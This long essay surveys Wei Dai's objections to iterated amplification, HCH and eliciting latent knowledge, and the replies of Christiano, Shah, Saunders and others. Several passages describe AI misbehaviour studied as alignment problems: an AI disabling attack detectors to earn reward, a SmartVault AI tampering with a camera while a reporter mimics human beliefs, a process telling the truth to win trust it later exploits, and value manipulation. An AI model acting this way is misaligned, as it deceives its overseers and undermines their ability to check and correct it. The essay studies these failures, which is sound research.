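# Wei Dai's objections to iterated amplification, debate and eliciting latent knowledge, 2019 to 2023

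## The argument from philosophical difficulty and the reply that AI can help

Wei Dai is a computer engineer known for work in cryptography and digital currency, and for many years of writing on decision theory and AI safety. Between 2019 and 2023, Dai questioned the leading proposals for making advanced AI safe, mostly in comments on the discussion site LessWrong and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical research. The proposals belong to prosaic alignment, which tries to align AI built with known machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. Dai's objections concerned three of them. Iterated amplification trains an AI to imitate a person helped by copies of the AI. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report information it has learned when people cannot check the answer.

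Paul Christiano, who helped develop all three approaches, aimed for intent alignment, the narrow goal of building an AI that tries to do what its user wants, whether or not it succeeds. Such an AI could still lack philosophical competence, the ability to make progress on questions such as ethics and decision theory and to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones. If a user asks whether software minds can suffer, for example, an AI without this ability may sincerely try to help and still leave the user confident in a wrong answer. Dai's central objection was that a whole civilisation could be misled in this way.

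### Five routes to a good outcome

Dai gave the reasoning behind the charge in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), a short post from February of that year. Its premise is that a good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. Assuming that everything else about the AI goes well, Dai could at first think of three ways to get those answers, and other people later suggested two more:

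1. People solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program the solutions into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it go right. They would need to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and could then build an AI that does philosophy by itself.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or runs simulations of humans who work on the problems.
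4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress after the arrival of AI but before the settlement of space. Humanity then spends thousands or millions of years on the questions, perhaps with help from AI. Dai thought this idea of a "long reflection" came from an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill.
5. AIs are corrigible to their users, meaning that they help the users stay informed and in control and accept their corrections. Some users care about philosophy, and their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they find the answers. Enough users have to care for the future to turn out mostly good, and ignorance must not cause a disaster in the meantime.

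Dai named three obstacles: competitive pressure, the difficulty of coordination, and "human safety problems", the ways in which people's own values and judgement can fail them. Dai's experience suggests that the philosophical problems are unlikely to be solved in advance. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) recounts Dai's years of work on probability and decision theory, which many others had also studied without, in Dai's judgement, reaching a full solution. Dai also admitted to making little progress while working alone on metaphilosophy. An AI that learns philosophy from humans would learn from people who, Dai wrote in the same thread, do a lot of bad philosophy and often fail to recognise good philosophy. A long reflection would require rivals to pause together for at least a century, by Dai's guess. The corrigible approach depends on protecting users from influences that would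 corrupt their values before they finish thinking. One commenter added that even if the universe were divided fairly, people could still be horrified by what others did with their shares.

Dai concludes that any of the routes might work, but each can fail at several points, so success is harder than it would be if philosophy were easy. A commenter called Shmi still suspected an argument from lack of imagination, since Dai had listed only the ways Dai could think of. Dai agreed about the list, but asked whether repeated failure to find an easy way was evidence of difficulty. Shmi granted that it was, citing quantum gravity as a parallel, but also gave an example that pointed the other way. Soviet physicists for years rejected a whole approach to particle physics because it led to a mathematical inconsistency, the Landau pole. Others carried on, and the resulting theory of electromagnetism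 became the most precise in physics, with the inconsistency still in it. Perhaps AI alignment could likewise succeed on unfinished foundations.

William Saunders, an alignment researcher, made a related point. He argued that solving philosophical problems well enough for a "pretty good" future might be fairly easy, even if an optimal future requires answers that are very hard or impossible to reach. Dai's argument, he said, seemed to assume that the modest goal was hard as well. Dai replied that there was a significant chance of getting lucky. For example, Dai had suggested in an earlier essay, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, that humanity might be able to influence universes far larger or richer than its own. If that turned out to be impossible or not worthwhile, people would lose nothing by never understanding the question. But Dai said that anyone trying to minimise existential risk should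 not count on such luck.

This only partly satisfied Saunders, whose idea of a pretty good future was something like human descendants living happy lives. That future would still be possible if whatever lies in other universes were lost. Saunders therefore accepted the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, because large amounts of value were at risk, but not as proof that efforts at a decent future were doomed without a philosophical breakthrough. The distinction is fair, and the answer about luck does not remove it, because that answer shows only that the modest goal might be hard. Dai's better reply was a second essay, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, on AI that damages people's values. Such damage could spoil the modest future as well as the grand one. Saunders did not take up this point, but it became central to Dai's exchange with Rohin Shah.

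### Could a corrigible AI help with the philosophy?

Shah, who edited a newsletter on alignment research, posted a draft assessment of the argument. To Shah, the problem seemed real and almost nobody was working on it, but Shah was most optimistic that the corrigible route would "just work". Researchers would solve alignment, and enough overseers (the people who evaluate and direct an AI's behaviour) would care about the philosophical questions to see them answered. Shah held this view tentatively, and the question seemed to be more about humans than about AI.

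Dai answered that caring was not enough. The overseers would also need protection from value corruption, a change in someone's values that the person would reject if they understood it. AI could bring about such changes, whether intended or accidental, and Dai had seen no plausible defence that did not require solving hard philosophical problems first.

Shah treated deliberate corruption as an incentive problem that called for strategy and policy work, and agreed that corrigible AI with good overseers would not clearly solve it. Shah was less worried about accidental corruption, arguing that overseers who want to get philosophy right will think about how their own values might drift, as some people already do. If they explain this concern to a corrigible AI and are cautious enough, the AI will take care not to corrupt them.

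Dai found several weak points in this picture:

- Companies compete for customers, so an AI would probably end up answering to its end users. Those users would then have to be cautious and philosophically serious themselves. The alternative is a group of providers who agree to keep dangerous choices away from the public, and such an agreement fails once the technology leaks or someone reinvents it.
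- If AIs answer to overseers or their companies instead, those people hold tremendous power, which corrupts in its own way. A cautious person would avoid putting anyone in that position, but may not know how.
- In a fast-moving world an AI has to ask its overseer about many things it is unsure of, and the questions themselves may corrupt the overseer. Caution gives the AI no way of knowing which questions are safe to ask.

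Shah agreed with Dai about the power of overseers. For end users, Shah hoped that overseers would hold most of the power and that broader governance would stop everyone else from doing great harm. The remaining difficulties seemed to Shah unrelated to AI. A question that corrupts a person would also corrupt them if they thought of it unaided, and people who don't know how to be cautious can ask the AI to help them find out. The person and the AI could even develop a theory of value corruption together, with the AI holding back risky questions until the theory was ready. But delay is a disadvantage in the fast-moving and competitive world that Dai described, and an AI that holds back its questions may also have to hold back its help.

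Dai then proposed two technical alternatives. People could solve metaphilosophy well enough for an AI to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Or they could take what Dai called a hybrid approach, in which the AI ultimately defers to idealised humans and so can recover from the corruption of actual ones. Shah asked whether the objections to corrigible AI applied equally to these alternatives. Dai thought they did not, because a merely corrigible AI lacks an independent standard such as a sound account of philosophical reasoning or idealised humans to consult. With either of these, a sufficiently powerful AI could undo the damage afterwards, for instance by persuading the user back.

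Shah's most important reply was that if metaphilosophy or idealised humans proved the most promising approach, the overseer and the corrigible AI could still pursue it together, and the work should only be easier with the AI than without it. Dai doubted that the AI would make it easier, because metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. He argued that if people had made little progress on it by the time AI reached human level, the AI probably would not help much either, and certainly not as much as it sped up technology. Dai also wanted the hybrid design to have a head start, since an AI that switched to it late would probably not undo any earlier corruption.

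Shah saw two ways to read Dai's doubt and thought neither was a reason to start work now. The first was that metaphilosophy is too hard for AI to help with, which would be true whether or not people began early. The second was that AI cannot help unless people have first tried for themselves. Shah saw no argument for this, since people who had put the subject off could tell the AI that they cared about it.

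Shah then identified the crux as whether the gap between technology on one side and philosophy and metaphilosophy on the other "will grow faster than it would have without AI". Technology already advances faster than philosophy, and both Shah and Dai expected that to continue. They also agreed that AI was not the original source of the problem. Dai would have worried about a world that reached space without AI, but thought philosophy would have a better chance of keeping up in that world.

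Shah's wording needs refining, because Dai's argument depends on whether AI speeds up technology more than it speeds up philosophy. If AI made both ten times faster, the distance between them would grow ten times faster, but people would still have done as much philosophy as before by the time any given dangerous technology arrived.

Dai offered two reasons to think so. First, the most obvious way to use machine learning for philosophy, training on human philosophy, looked risky, and nobody had proposed a better one. People would therefore have to accept either the extra risk or slower progress in philosophy. Second, developers would spend more on technical ability than on philosophical ability, as the whole economy already does, because the market pays for technical ability.

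Shah answered that technology has a data problem too, because real experiments are slow and yield few examples, while a great deal of philosophical writing is on the internet. Shah also expected AI systems to acquire their abilities in roughly the way humans did, and so to have similar strengths and weaknesses. Shah added that humans are only just capable of philosophy, which might leave more room for improvement there than in engineering. Shah described these intuitions as fragile and probably wrong.

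Dai replied that the scientific literature must be at least ten times larger than the philosophical one, and that scientists, unlike philosophers, have experiments, simulations and real-world outcomes to show them when an idea is wrong. Dai argued that even sparse checks of this kind keep technological work from going badly wrong, so developers can push machine learning much harder there. Shah accepted this for AI that works on the problems directly. For AI that has to work through human reasoning, as in iterated amplification, Shah saw the point as a reason for pessimism about metaphilosophy, but not clearly as a reason to expect technology to benefit more than philosophy.

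Dai conceded that AI might become good at philosophy, as humans did, for reasons nobody understands. But if that did not happen, people would find out only once human-level AI had arrived. Dai also asked how anyone who hadn't solved metaphilosophy could know whether an AI that seemed to help was really helping. Shah called the risk of relying on something so poorly understood a strong argument for Dai's position. By then Shah had removed the optimistic line from the newsletter for lack of good arguments, but remained optimistic. Dai had said that the case against corrigible AI was not conclusive and that people with a talent for that work should do it.

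### Four years later: *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*

By September 2023 Dai's question had changed from how to solve metaphilosophy to why almost nobody else was trying. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* Dai described a path from science through probability and decision theory to the nature of philosophy itself, on which every step had left behind perhaps 90 to 99 per cent of the company. The post also summarises, mostly from private conversations, the positions of four people in AI safety whom Dai left anonymous:

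- Person A expects the first human-level AI to gain a large lead. If it is aligned, it can quickly make digital copies of human minds and leave the philosophical questions to them.
- Person B thinks that ensuring philosophical competence will not be very hard, and has a specific idea for doing so, but has been too busy to publish or discuss it.
- Person C keeps metaphilosophy at the back of their mind while working mostly on other parts of AI safety.
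- Person D considers the problem important and too neglected, but believes they are better suited to solving intent alignment.

Dai thought humanity was far from having this situation under control, and the list supports that judgment. Only A and B have a reason to expect a solution. A's reason depends on one particular course of events, and only people B confides in can examine B's. C and D do not dispute the problem. Four people Dai happened to know are not a survey of the field, but it is significant that none of them rejected the argument.

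Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, rejected much of Dai's argument. Leahy objected in the comments that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, so good philosophy needs feedback from the world. Leahy expected to clear up more philosophical confusion by building a company than by thinking hard in isolation. When Dai asked which philosophical questions that would settle, Leahy asked in return what anyone can make progress on without such contact. Leahy argued that physicists build particle accelerators to get their evidence, and that someone who wants to understand the foundations of philosophy should expect to do something equally strenuous, such as founding institutions or persuading people.

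In a later thread, where another commenter repeated Leahy's question, Dai answered that people do make progress without constant feedback, but very slowly, and suggested that a lack of clear and quick feedback may be what makes a problem philosophical. For example, it is hard to see what experiment would show a person which things to value for their own sake. Leahy and Dai therefore agree more than they seem to about why philosophy is difficult. Leahy's claim that reasoning goes astray without feedback describes the same asymmetry that Dai had raised with Shah, and if Leahy is right, an AI that produces philosophy quickly has more opportunity to go wrong.

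Leahy also doubted that there is any correct way to do philosophy. Dai had considered the same possibility and wished more people would study it. Another commenter argued that this would make the matter more urgent, because if there is no right method for an AI to discover, people have to decide which methods they endorse before they hand the work over. Leahy thought the position reasonable, but put survival first and favoured legal limits on the computing power used to train AI, to buy time. Dai worried that a pause could end too soon. Most campaigns for a pause rest on the danger of AI deceiving people or seizing control, so if researchers solve that problem early, the case for a pause disappears, leaving less time for the philosophical problems.

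### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence on the crux is indirect and leans only slightly towards Dai. In October 2026 OpenAI released 337 AI-generated results on open mathematical problems (Weinberg 2026, *Those OpenAI Math Results*). Philosophy journals have also published AI-written articles (Weinberg 2026, *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*), but their editors have no proof checker to test whether the conclusions are true. If AI gains most where answers can be checked, it is speeding up technology more than philosophy, as Dai expected. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, is less worried about ability. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) expects sufficiently advanced AI to become capable of the philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and thinks the main difficulty is getting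 it to do that philosophy rather than some other kind. Carlsmith would have safe early AIs help with much of the harder work, which is close to Shah's answer of 2019, but makes an exception for manipulation, because those AIs would already be in a position to manipulate the people they were helping. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is also hopeful, but grants that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable. Dai remains unconvinced. Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy* discussed whether the wisdom of the leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. Replying to Carlsmith's essay, Dai asked what happens if AIs surpass humans in most fields while their philosophy lags or comes out distorted, and thought that by then it would probably be too late to stop. Dai later saw one narrow way to avoid this outcome,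 which would require the AIs themselves to recognise that they were bad at philosophy and understand what followed from it.

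## Iterated amplification: can a tree of human judgments be trusted?

Shah's hope that people and a corrigible AI could do philosophy together assumes that someone knows how to build such an AI. Christiano's proposal was iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. It starts with a person whose judgement seems trustworthy and tries to extend that judgement to questions too large for one person. Training alternates between two steps:

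1. In amplification, the person receives a question, splits it into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the current AI and combines their answers. The group is slow, but it can do more than the person or the AI could alone.
2. In distillation, developers train a new model to produce the group's answers directly. The new model is much faster than the group, and copies of it become the assistants in the next round.

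The group can also rate a model's proposed actions instead of supplying answers for it to copy. *My understanding of how IDA works*, a page on Issa Rice's personal wiki, describes a late stage of this version, in which teams of AI assistants do nearly all the rating. They consult the original person, Hugh, only on details such as whether he likes chocolate, and he no longer needs to understand the overall plan.

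If distillation lost nothing and the rounds never ended, the result would be HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an imaginary person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Suppose the question is where to buy a house. The person at the top asks one copy about each town. Each of those copies asks others about safety, prices and whether the shops are within walking distance, and the copy asked about prices may ask another about a single street. Each copy reports back to the one that asked it, so the person at the top compares a few summaries instead of thousands of facts.

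William Saunders explains in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) that HCH's abilities limit what the real method could achieve. He also stresses that Christiano's claim was modest. Christiano aimed for an AI about as capable as some known but unaligned machine-learning method, and did not promise that it would never misunderstand its user's values or cause a catastrophe by mistake.

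### Judgement in small pieces

The house question can be divided neatly because each part makes sense by itself. In 2018 Dai questioned whether the judgement needed to help someone safely can be divided the same way.

Christiano wanted each copy to see only a tiny part of the problem so that developers could test the person's reactions beforehand. Some inputs, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might corrupt the person who reads them, and a corrupted copy could pass the message on through the whole tree. Christiano guessed that a set of 10^8 possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10^30 probably unsafe. Saunders calculated that, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, these sets are roughly the size of all two-word phrases and all seven-word phrases.

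Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) replies to this plan. Translators know much that they cannot put into words and can use only when they see a whole sentence. Dai suspected that people's sense of how to help someone while leaving them in control works similarly. An overseer who sees only fragments cannot use that knowledge, and so reads too literally and misses ambiguities without noticing. Showing the overseer larger pieces lets them use it but brings back the risk of corruption. The AI could instead learn these skills later from other people, but it would then face the same choice about how much to show those people.

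Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "corrigible". Dai imagined asking an AI to make money and finding that it had secretly hacked a bank, unaware that its user would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence. He would call the AI incorrigible only if, for example, it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. Dai acknowledged that he had misunderstood Christiano's term, but still wanted to know how a system built from such small pieces would become competent enough to be useful.

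Dai asked for a worked example and supplied a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. Christiano's tree would split the sentence at every possible point and have copies list the plausible meanings of each part. Other copies would judge which combinations made sense and how likely anyone was to mean them. Christiano thought finding the second reading would take a much deeper tree, perhaps with a search through a very large database.

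Dai then asked how the system would learn from its mistakes. Suppose a customer returns a badly translated sentence. The original could mean A or B, the target language forced a choice, and the system chose wrongly. One large subtree had estimated the likelihood of A in that context, and another the likelihood of B. Correcting the error means finding which of their many small judgements should change. In a neural network, backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. With hand-written software, a programmer can inspect an intermediate result and ask whether it makes sense, but doing the same here would take a feel for the language that no copy in the tree can apply to the whole sentence.

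Saunders suggested working backwards from the correct answer. At each point in the tree, an overseer would ask how the answers from below would have to change to give a better result. Dai pointed out that a copy might have combined good answers badly, and that several different changes might each repair the result. Saunders thought the process could adjust all the inputs and try again, as backpropagation does, with each attempt taking about as much computation as running the tree once. Christiano didn't expect to use this mechanism. He would add the failure to a store of experience and trust the system to use it to make better decisions.

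In the remaining case, everyone involved lacks a concept they need. Dai's example was implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without stating it. If linguistics had missed such a concept, every copy would lack it too, and running the question again would not help. The system would have to discover the concept, which means doing science. Dai saw that this makes the proposal hard to test, because a defender can answer any apparent failure by saying that a sufficiently amplified system will invent the tools it lacks. Christiano replied that ordinary machine learning gets better at such tasks without doing science, and that amplification should use the same mechanism, whatever it is.

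There is some evidence that people can answer a large question by breaking it into small ones. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two people argued about the contents of a picture by making simpler and simpler claims, until a judge could settle the matter by looking at a single pixel. He believed the honest player could win quite easily. But a disagreement about what someone ought to want may not reduce to anything a judge can check the way he can check a pixel.

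### Does the person need a theory of value first?

Dai's questions about translation led to one about values. Linguists have workable theories of meaning, but Dai thought the standard theory of value, expected utility theory, lacked several things that Christiano's approach needs. The theory ranks choices by the probability-weighted sum of how good their possible outcomes would be. Among other things, Dai thought it needed ways to represent people's uncertainty about their own values and to revise those values as conditions change. He asked whether people would have to develop a better theory before training began, whether the amplified system could develop one before it tried to learn what users want, or whether it would have to improvise.

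Christiano expected the AI to improvise its understanding of human values, much as he thought people do when they start with informal ideas about value and make them more precise over time. Dai pointed out that people inherit or absorb assumptions about what humans value, and that their brains revise those assumptions in ways nobody understands. An AI might lack both advantages. It might then understand values worse than people do at the start, and might also be worse at improving its understanding later. Dai regarded these as separate risks, so good early behaviour would not rule out trouble in the long run.

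In reply, Christiano conceded that amplification aimed only at intent alignment, and that it might lead to a world where "moral progress has slowed relative to other kinds of progress" because nobody could automate it. That is close to the outcome Dai warned of in 2019. Christiano's safeguard was that the AI could admit ignorance or pass the question to some other process. Dai answered that either the AI or its user must be philosophically competent enough to see when this is necessary. Christiano granted that recognising one's own errors might be hard, but saw no reason to predict consistent overconfidence. He thought an AI that behaved reasonably in the short run would already have to be good at avoiding catastrophic overconfidence.

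### What the overseer has to know

Even an overseer with excellent judgement can reward the wrong behaviour. In Christiano's example, an AI is trained to protect its user from attack and earns a high reward whenever no attack seems to have taken place. The AI may learn to disable the means of detecting attacks, since that also earns the reward, and an overseer who does not know this will reward it. To prevent this, the overseer, with help from AI assistants, must know everything the trained model knows. Christiano called this task informed oversight.

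Dai asked why the overseer couldn't simply reject any action it did not understand. Christiano answered that many useful actions may work for reasons that are hard to discover, and an AI that has to avoid them will fall behind one that does not. Asking the model for an explanation is not enough either, because the model learns complicated regularities from its training data, and a few hints may not reveal them to the overseer.

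Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) tests this requirement on a difficult case. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was famous for results that came to him in sudden flashes. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them, so Zhu accepted that explicit reasoning can check such results. But Zhu doubted that HCH, which reasons in explicit verbal steps, could reproduce the intuitions behind them. Zhu therefore doubted that HCH could have all the knowledge of an AI that proved theorems in Ramanujan's style.

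Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the theorem prover, work out why it succeeded and then reason in the same way. Christiano had assumed that HCH could match the knowledge in a computation using a small, fixed multiple of the resources needed to simulate it. Dai thought the resources needed could grow much faster than that, because reverse-engineering a tangled algorithm might require new theory.

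Dai extended the idea in a second comment. Developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which changes its internal numbers in many small steps that each improve its performance slightly. Dai suggested that an overseer who understands everything the network is doing at every step is in effect writing a program by hand, through small changes from a random starting point. Nobody confirmed or denied this, so Dai posted it as a separate question on 20 March 2019.

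If the analogy holds, programming by nudges should be less effective than letting AIs design other AIs with any programming method they like. That is presumably less effective than machine learning without safety constraints, since otherwise such machine learning would not be the standard to beat. Dai therefore concluded that amplification had little hope of keeping up with it.

This objection is about competitiveness, not philosophy. It asks whether a safe method can yield AI about as capable and cheap as the unsafe alternative, and it would apply equally to an AI that did only chemistry. Dai's example in the 2018 thread was predicting a property of a molecule. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics might split the task into the steps of a physical simulation, and those steps could be much harder for a model to learn than the property itself.

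Christiano answered that the overseer needs to know which facts the model has learned, which is less than understanding everything it does. Linear regression, which fits a simple formula to data, probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, yet running one is far easier than choosing the formula by hand. The analogy with programming fails here because the training method chooses the nudges, and the overseer only has to keep up with what the model learns from them. But a simple regression is weak evidence that an overseer can keep up with a large network.

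### Trusting an intuition because it works

Christiano also denied that the overseer must be able to explain every intuition. An overseer may use one "because it works", and must do more only when the intuition also reflects facts about the world that can't be tested on the data used to establish trust in it. Suppose an overseer comes to trust Ramanujan-like intuitions by comparing them with proofs, and the same intuitions also suggest statements that nobody can prove. The overseer can still infer from the record that the process produces true statements, and so trust the unproven ones. For Christiano, this inference required that "it produces true statements" was more probable at the outset than "it produces true statements just in the cases I can check".

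Dai replied that this condition is too weak, and a short calculation shows why. Call the first hypothesis T, for true everywhere, and the second C, for true only where checkable. Suppose the process passes 1,000 checks. Both hypotheses predict every success with certainty, so Bayes' rule gives:

odds of T to C after the checks = odds before × (1^1000 ÷ 1^1000) = odds before

The checks rule out ordinary unreliability, since a process that was right 99 per cent of the time, independently on each check, would pass all 1,000 with a probability of about 1 in 23,000. But they do not help distinguish T from C. If the overseer began with odds of 51 to 49 in favour of T, and these are the only hypotheses left, Christiano's condition is met and the chance of C is still 49 per cent. Dai therefore said that the probability of the bad hypothesis could be almost 50 per cent, which did not seem safe. The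 danger is greater in a method that relies on such judgements repeatedly. Even if each judgement had only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that 100 of them were all right would be only about 37 per cent.

Christiano asked where the 50 per cent came from. The question is fair, because Dai's number is the worst case the condition allows, not an estimate. If C began at one in a million, it would stay there. But the safety would then come from the overseer's initial assumptions, and the long record of success would add nothing to it. To do better, the overseer would need ways to check more cases or look inside the process.

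Christiano also answered that C is probably not catastrophic by itself, but becomes so when the process chooses its outputs for their effects, telling the truth to win trust that it means to exploit later. He had already named this as the hard case, and thought the overseer must know about any such plan. The exchange ended there. This division of the problem is reasonable for competitiveness and deliberate treachery. It is less reassuring for philosophy, where most conclusions cannot be checked and a process could be wrong about nearly all of them without any hostile intent.

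### Why copy human reasoning at all?

Dai raised the philosophical objection directly with Christiano in July 2023, during a discussion of OpenAI's alignment plans. Christiano had said that the approach of Jan Leike, who helped lead that work, did not depend on the "goodness of HCH". Dai asked him why anyone should think HCH was good, since he had looked for positive arguments and had not found many.

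Dai thought human reasoning was too unreliable to be an obvious model for AI. For example, most professional decision theorists appear to favour two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a highly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected you to leave behind an open box containing a thousand. Two-boxers take both boxes because the contents are already fixed, so they nearly always miss the million. Dai also mentioned people's overconfidence about moral questions and the nature of morality, and asked how future historians would explain that HCH had been a good target for AI despite all this.

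Christiano did not answer in the thread, though he replied at length when Dai asked about Leike's plan. Two-boxing is a contested example, since its defenders think they are right. But one side must be mistaken, so a large share of the specialists are wrong about a basic question of rational choice after decades of argument. Consulting copies does not obviously help, because copies can catch each other's random slips but share the same convictions, just as all of Dai's imagined linguists lacked the same concept. But HCH would allow far more thinking than any profession has ever done, which might correct some errors.

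The problem is harder when each copy sees only a tiny input. Saunders noted in 2018 that developers would then first need to understand metaphilosophy well enough to write it out as explicit steps. With larger inputs, they could leave more of the work to a capable person's judgement.

Christiano's comments in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* suggest that HCH may not need to be right about decision theory if it can recognise which choices to postpone. He argued that it takes little philosophical skill to see that a permanently binding agreement is a serious step, even if judging the agreement takes a great deal. This helps with plainly irreversible choices, but it helps less if the copies accept a bad argument about ethics and report it confidently to a user who believes them, because nobody involved would see a reason to stop.

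## Eliciting latent knowledge: blocking manipulation without blocking good arguments

Under iterated amplification, an overseer has to know whatever the trained model knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in December 2021, treats this requirement as a research problem in its own right, ELK for short. The report seeks a training method that would solve ELK even in the worst case. Dai's questions were about two appendices on how far true answers to simple questions could go towards giving a powerful AI acceptable goals.

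### The diamond and the camera

The main example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI does. The AI's predictor takes recent footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI carries out a sequence that this model rates highly.

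Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One may stop a thief, while another lets the thief take the diamond and leaves the camera pointing at a picture of it. The footage looks the same, so people approve of both. More cameras would help only until the AI found a plan that fooled them all, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* seeks a solution that doesn't require owners to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

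But the predictor can forecast the footage after such a theft only if its calculations account for the tampering. In this sense it "knows" that the camera no longer shows the room. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes adding a reporter, another part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer, for example because a weak AI is running the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

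- The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as the answer.

As long as people label every training case correctly, the honest reporter and the human simulator give the same answers and get the same score. Their answers differ when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, which is when the owner most needs the truth. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator scores better than the honest reporter because it copies their mistakes.

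"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" presents its search for a solution as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a plausible case where it fails. One proposal looks for odd patterns in a human simulator's answers. Suppose an innocent-looking action has a 49 per cent chance of causing hidden tampering and a 1 per cent chance of really protecting the diamond. The diamond then looks safe about half the time. People who don't understand the action think the two explanations are equally likely, so a human simulator gives each a probability of about 25 per cent. It also answers that they almost never occur together, since either one is enough to explain the footage. Developers could penalise that pattern, but the breaker can describe a dishonest reporter that adjusts its answers just enough to hide it.

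None of the methods in the report works in the worst case. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. A reviewer of ARC's announcement, looking back on the work that followed in 2022, still called ELK an open problem.

### Questions with clear answers

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is limited to what ARC calls narrow elicitation, which means getting true answers to questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew the facts. Ajeya Cotra explained the limit in the comments on ARC's announcement. A thief may use technology that nobody could explain to the diamond's owner, but the owner still understands what it means for the diamond to be gone, so the reporter has to reveal that it is gone. Mark Xu added that ARC was not trying to solve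 cases in which people would need to deliberate further before they could answer.

This leaves out most philosophical questions. Christiano and colleagues give the example of deciding whether an alien form of life has moral value, which may require concepts people do not yet have. They also list designing "a philosophically competent reasoner" among the problems they are not working on. They hope AI can keep people safe while people become wiser, so that people can answer the hard questions later. This is close to the corrigible route Dai described in 2019, and it has the weakness Dai pointed out to Shah, which is that something may corrupt people's values before they finish thinking.

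### A filter for manipulation

Narrow elicitation would not reliably reveal such corruption. Suppose Bob says that the capital of France is Paris, but a tiny machine in his brain produced the answer. A reporter that says he learned it at school is wrong, because people have an ordinary explanation for Bob's answer and that explanation is false. Suppose instead that someone asks Bob for a random number and he says seven. People expect no explanation beyond chance, so *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* would accept "chance" as the answer even if a machine had influenced him. A manipulator can therefore go unreported by influencing people in ways that look to them like chance.

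"Eliciting latent knowledge" describes a hypothetical ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends their time making them. The viewer can review their reasoning and find nothing wrong. An AI that served only the viewer's considered opinion would help make the paperclips.

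The appendix on subtle manipulation suggests a filter that does not require understanding how the advertisement works. Before watching, the viewer had no strong preference among the many advertisements they might have seen, so the AI can compare the versions of the viewer who would have seen each one. If nearly all of them dislike the paperclip future, the AI gives little weight to the one who loves it. The filter relies on manipulation being rare by default, because it happens only when someone chooses their actions very carefully.

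In an example with invented numbers, the marketer considers 100 advertisements, only one of which would convert the viewer. Five years later, each of the 100 possible viewers rates two futures from 0 to 100.

| | Each of the 99 unconverted viewers | The one converted viewer | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A future full of paperclips | 5 | 100 | 5.95 |
| An ordinary human future | 80 | 0 | 79.2 |

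The marketer runs the advertisement that works, so the actual viewer is converted. An AI that follows this viewer's ratings chooses paperclips, while an AI that follows the average chooses the ordinary future and has a reason to protect the viewer from the advertisement.

Dai first objected that the converted viewer might not be unusual. In most possible worlds, unaligned AIs might agree to adopt a weighted average of their goals. Most of the advertisements would then promote the same combined goal, and the filter would give the AIs an extra reason to agree. Christiano began to answer, then realised that he and Dai were making different comparisons. Dai was imagining AIs with different goals, while Christiano kept the manipulator's goal fixed and varied only the advertisement. The other 99 advertisements were therefore ones the manipulator had considered and rejected because they would not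 work. Dai added a note to his comment saying it was based on a misunderstanding.

Christiano's first answer raised a separate difficulty. If two AIs are trying to convert the same person and one fails, the other may succeed, so changing only one AI's choice may not change the result. The filter would have to vary all the manipulators' decisions together, and Christiano did not know whether that was realistic.

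### The friend's good argument

After the misunderstanding was cleared up, Dai asked why the filter would not also remove good arguments. Suppose a friend could say any of 100 things over dinner, and one of them is a sound argument that would convince the listener to care about the suffering of fish. The listener would be appalled by a future full of fish farms after hearing that argument, but content with it after hearing any of the other 99 things. The AI averages the ratings of all 100 possible versions of the listener, as before, so the sound argument gets almost no weight.

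Christiano accepted this. He said if the filter worked well, it would block anything that significantly changed a person's values unless the person specifically wanted that influence. People can want to hear certain arguments, just as they want food and not a random collection of atoms. But they may be unable to decide whether a friend is helping or manipulating them, or even to define the difference. Christiano did not expect the method to give an AI any reason to clarify that distinction, so people would have to work it out for themselves.

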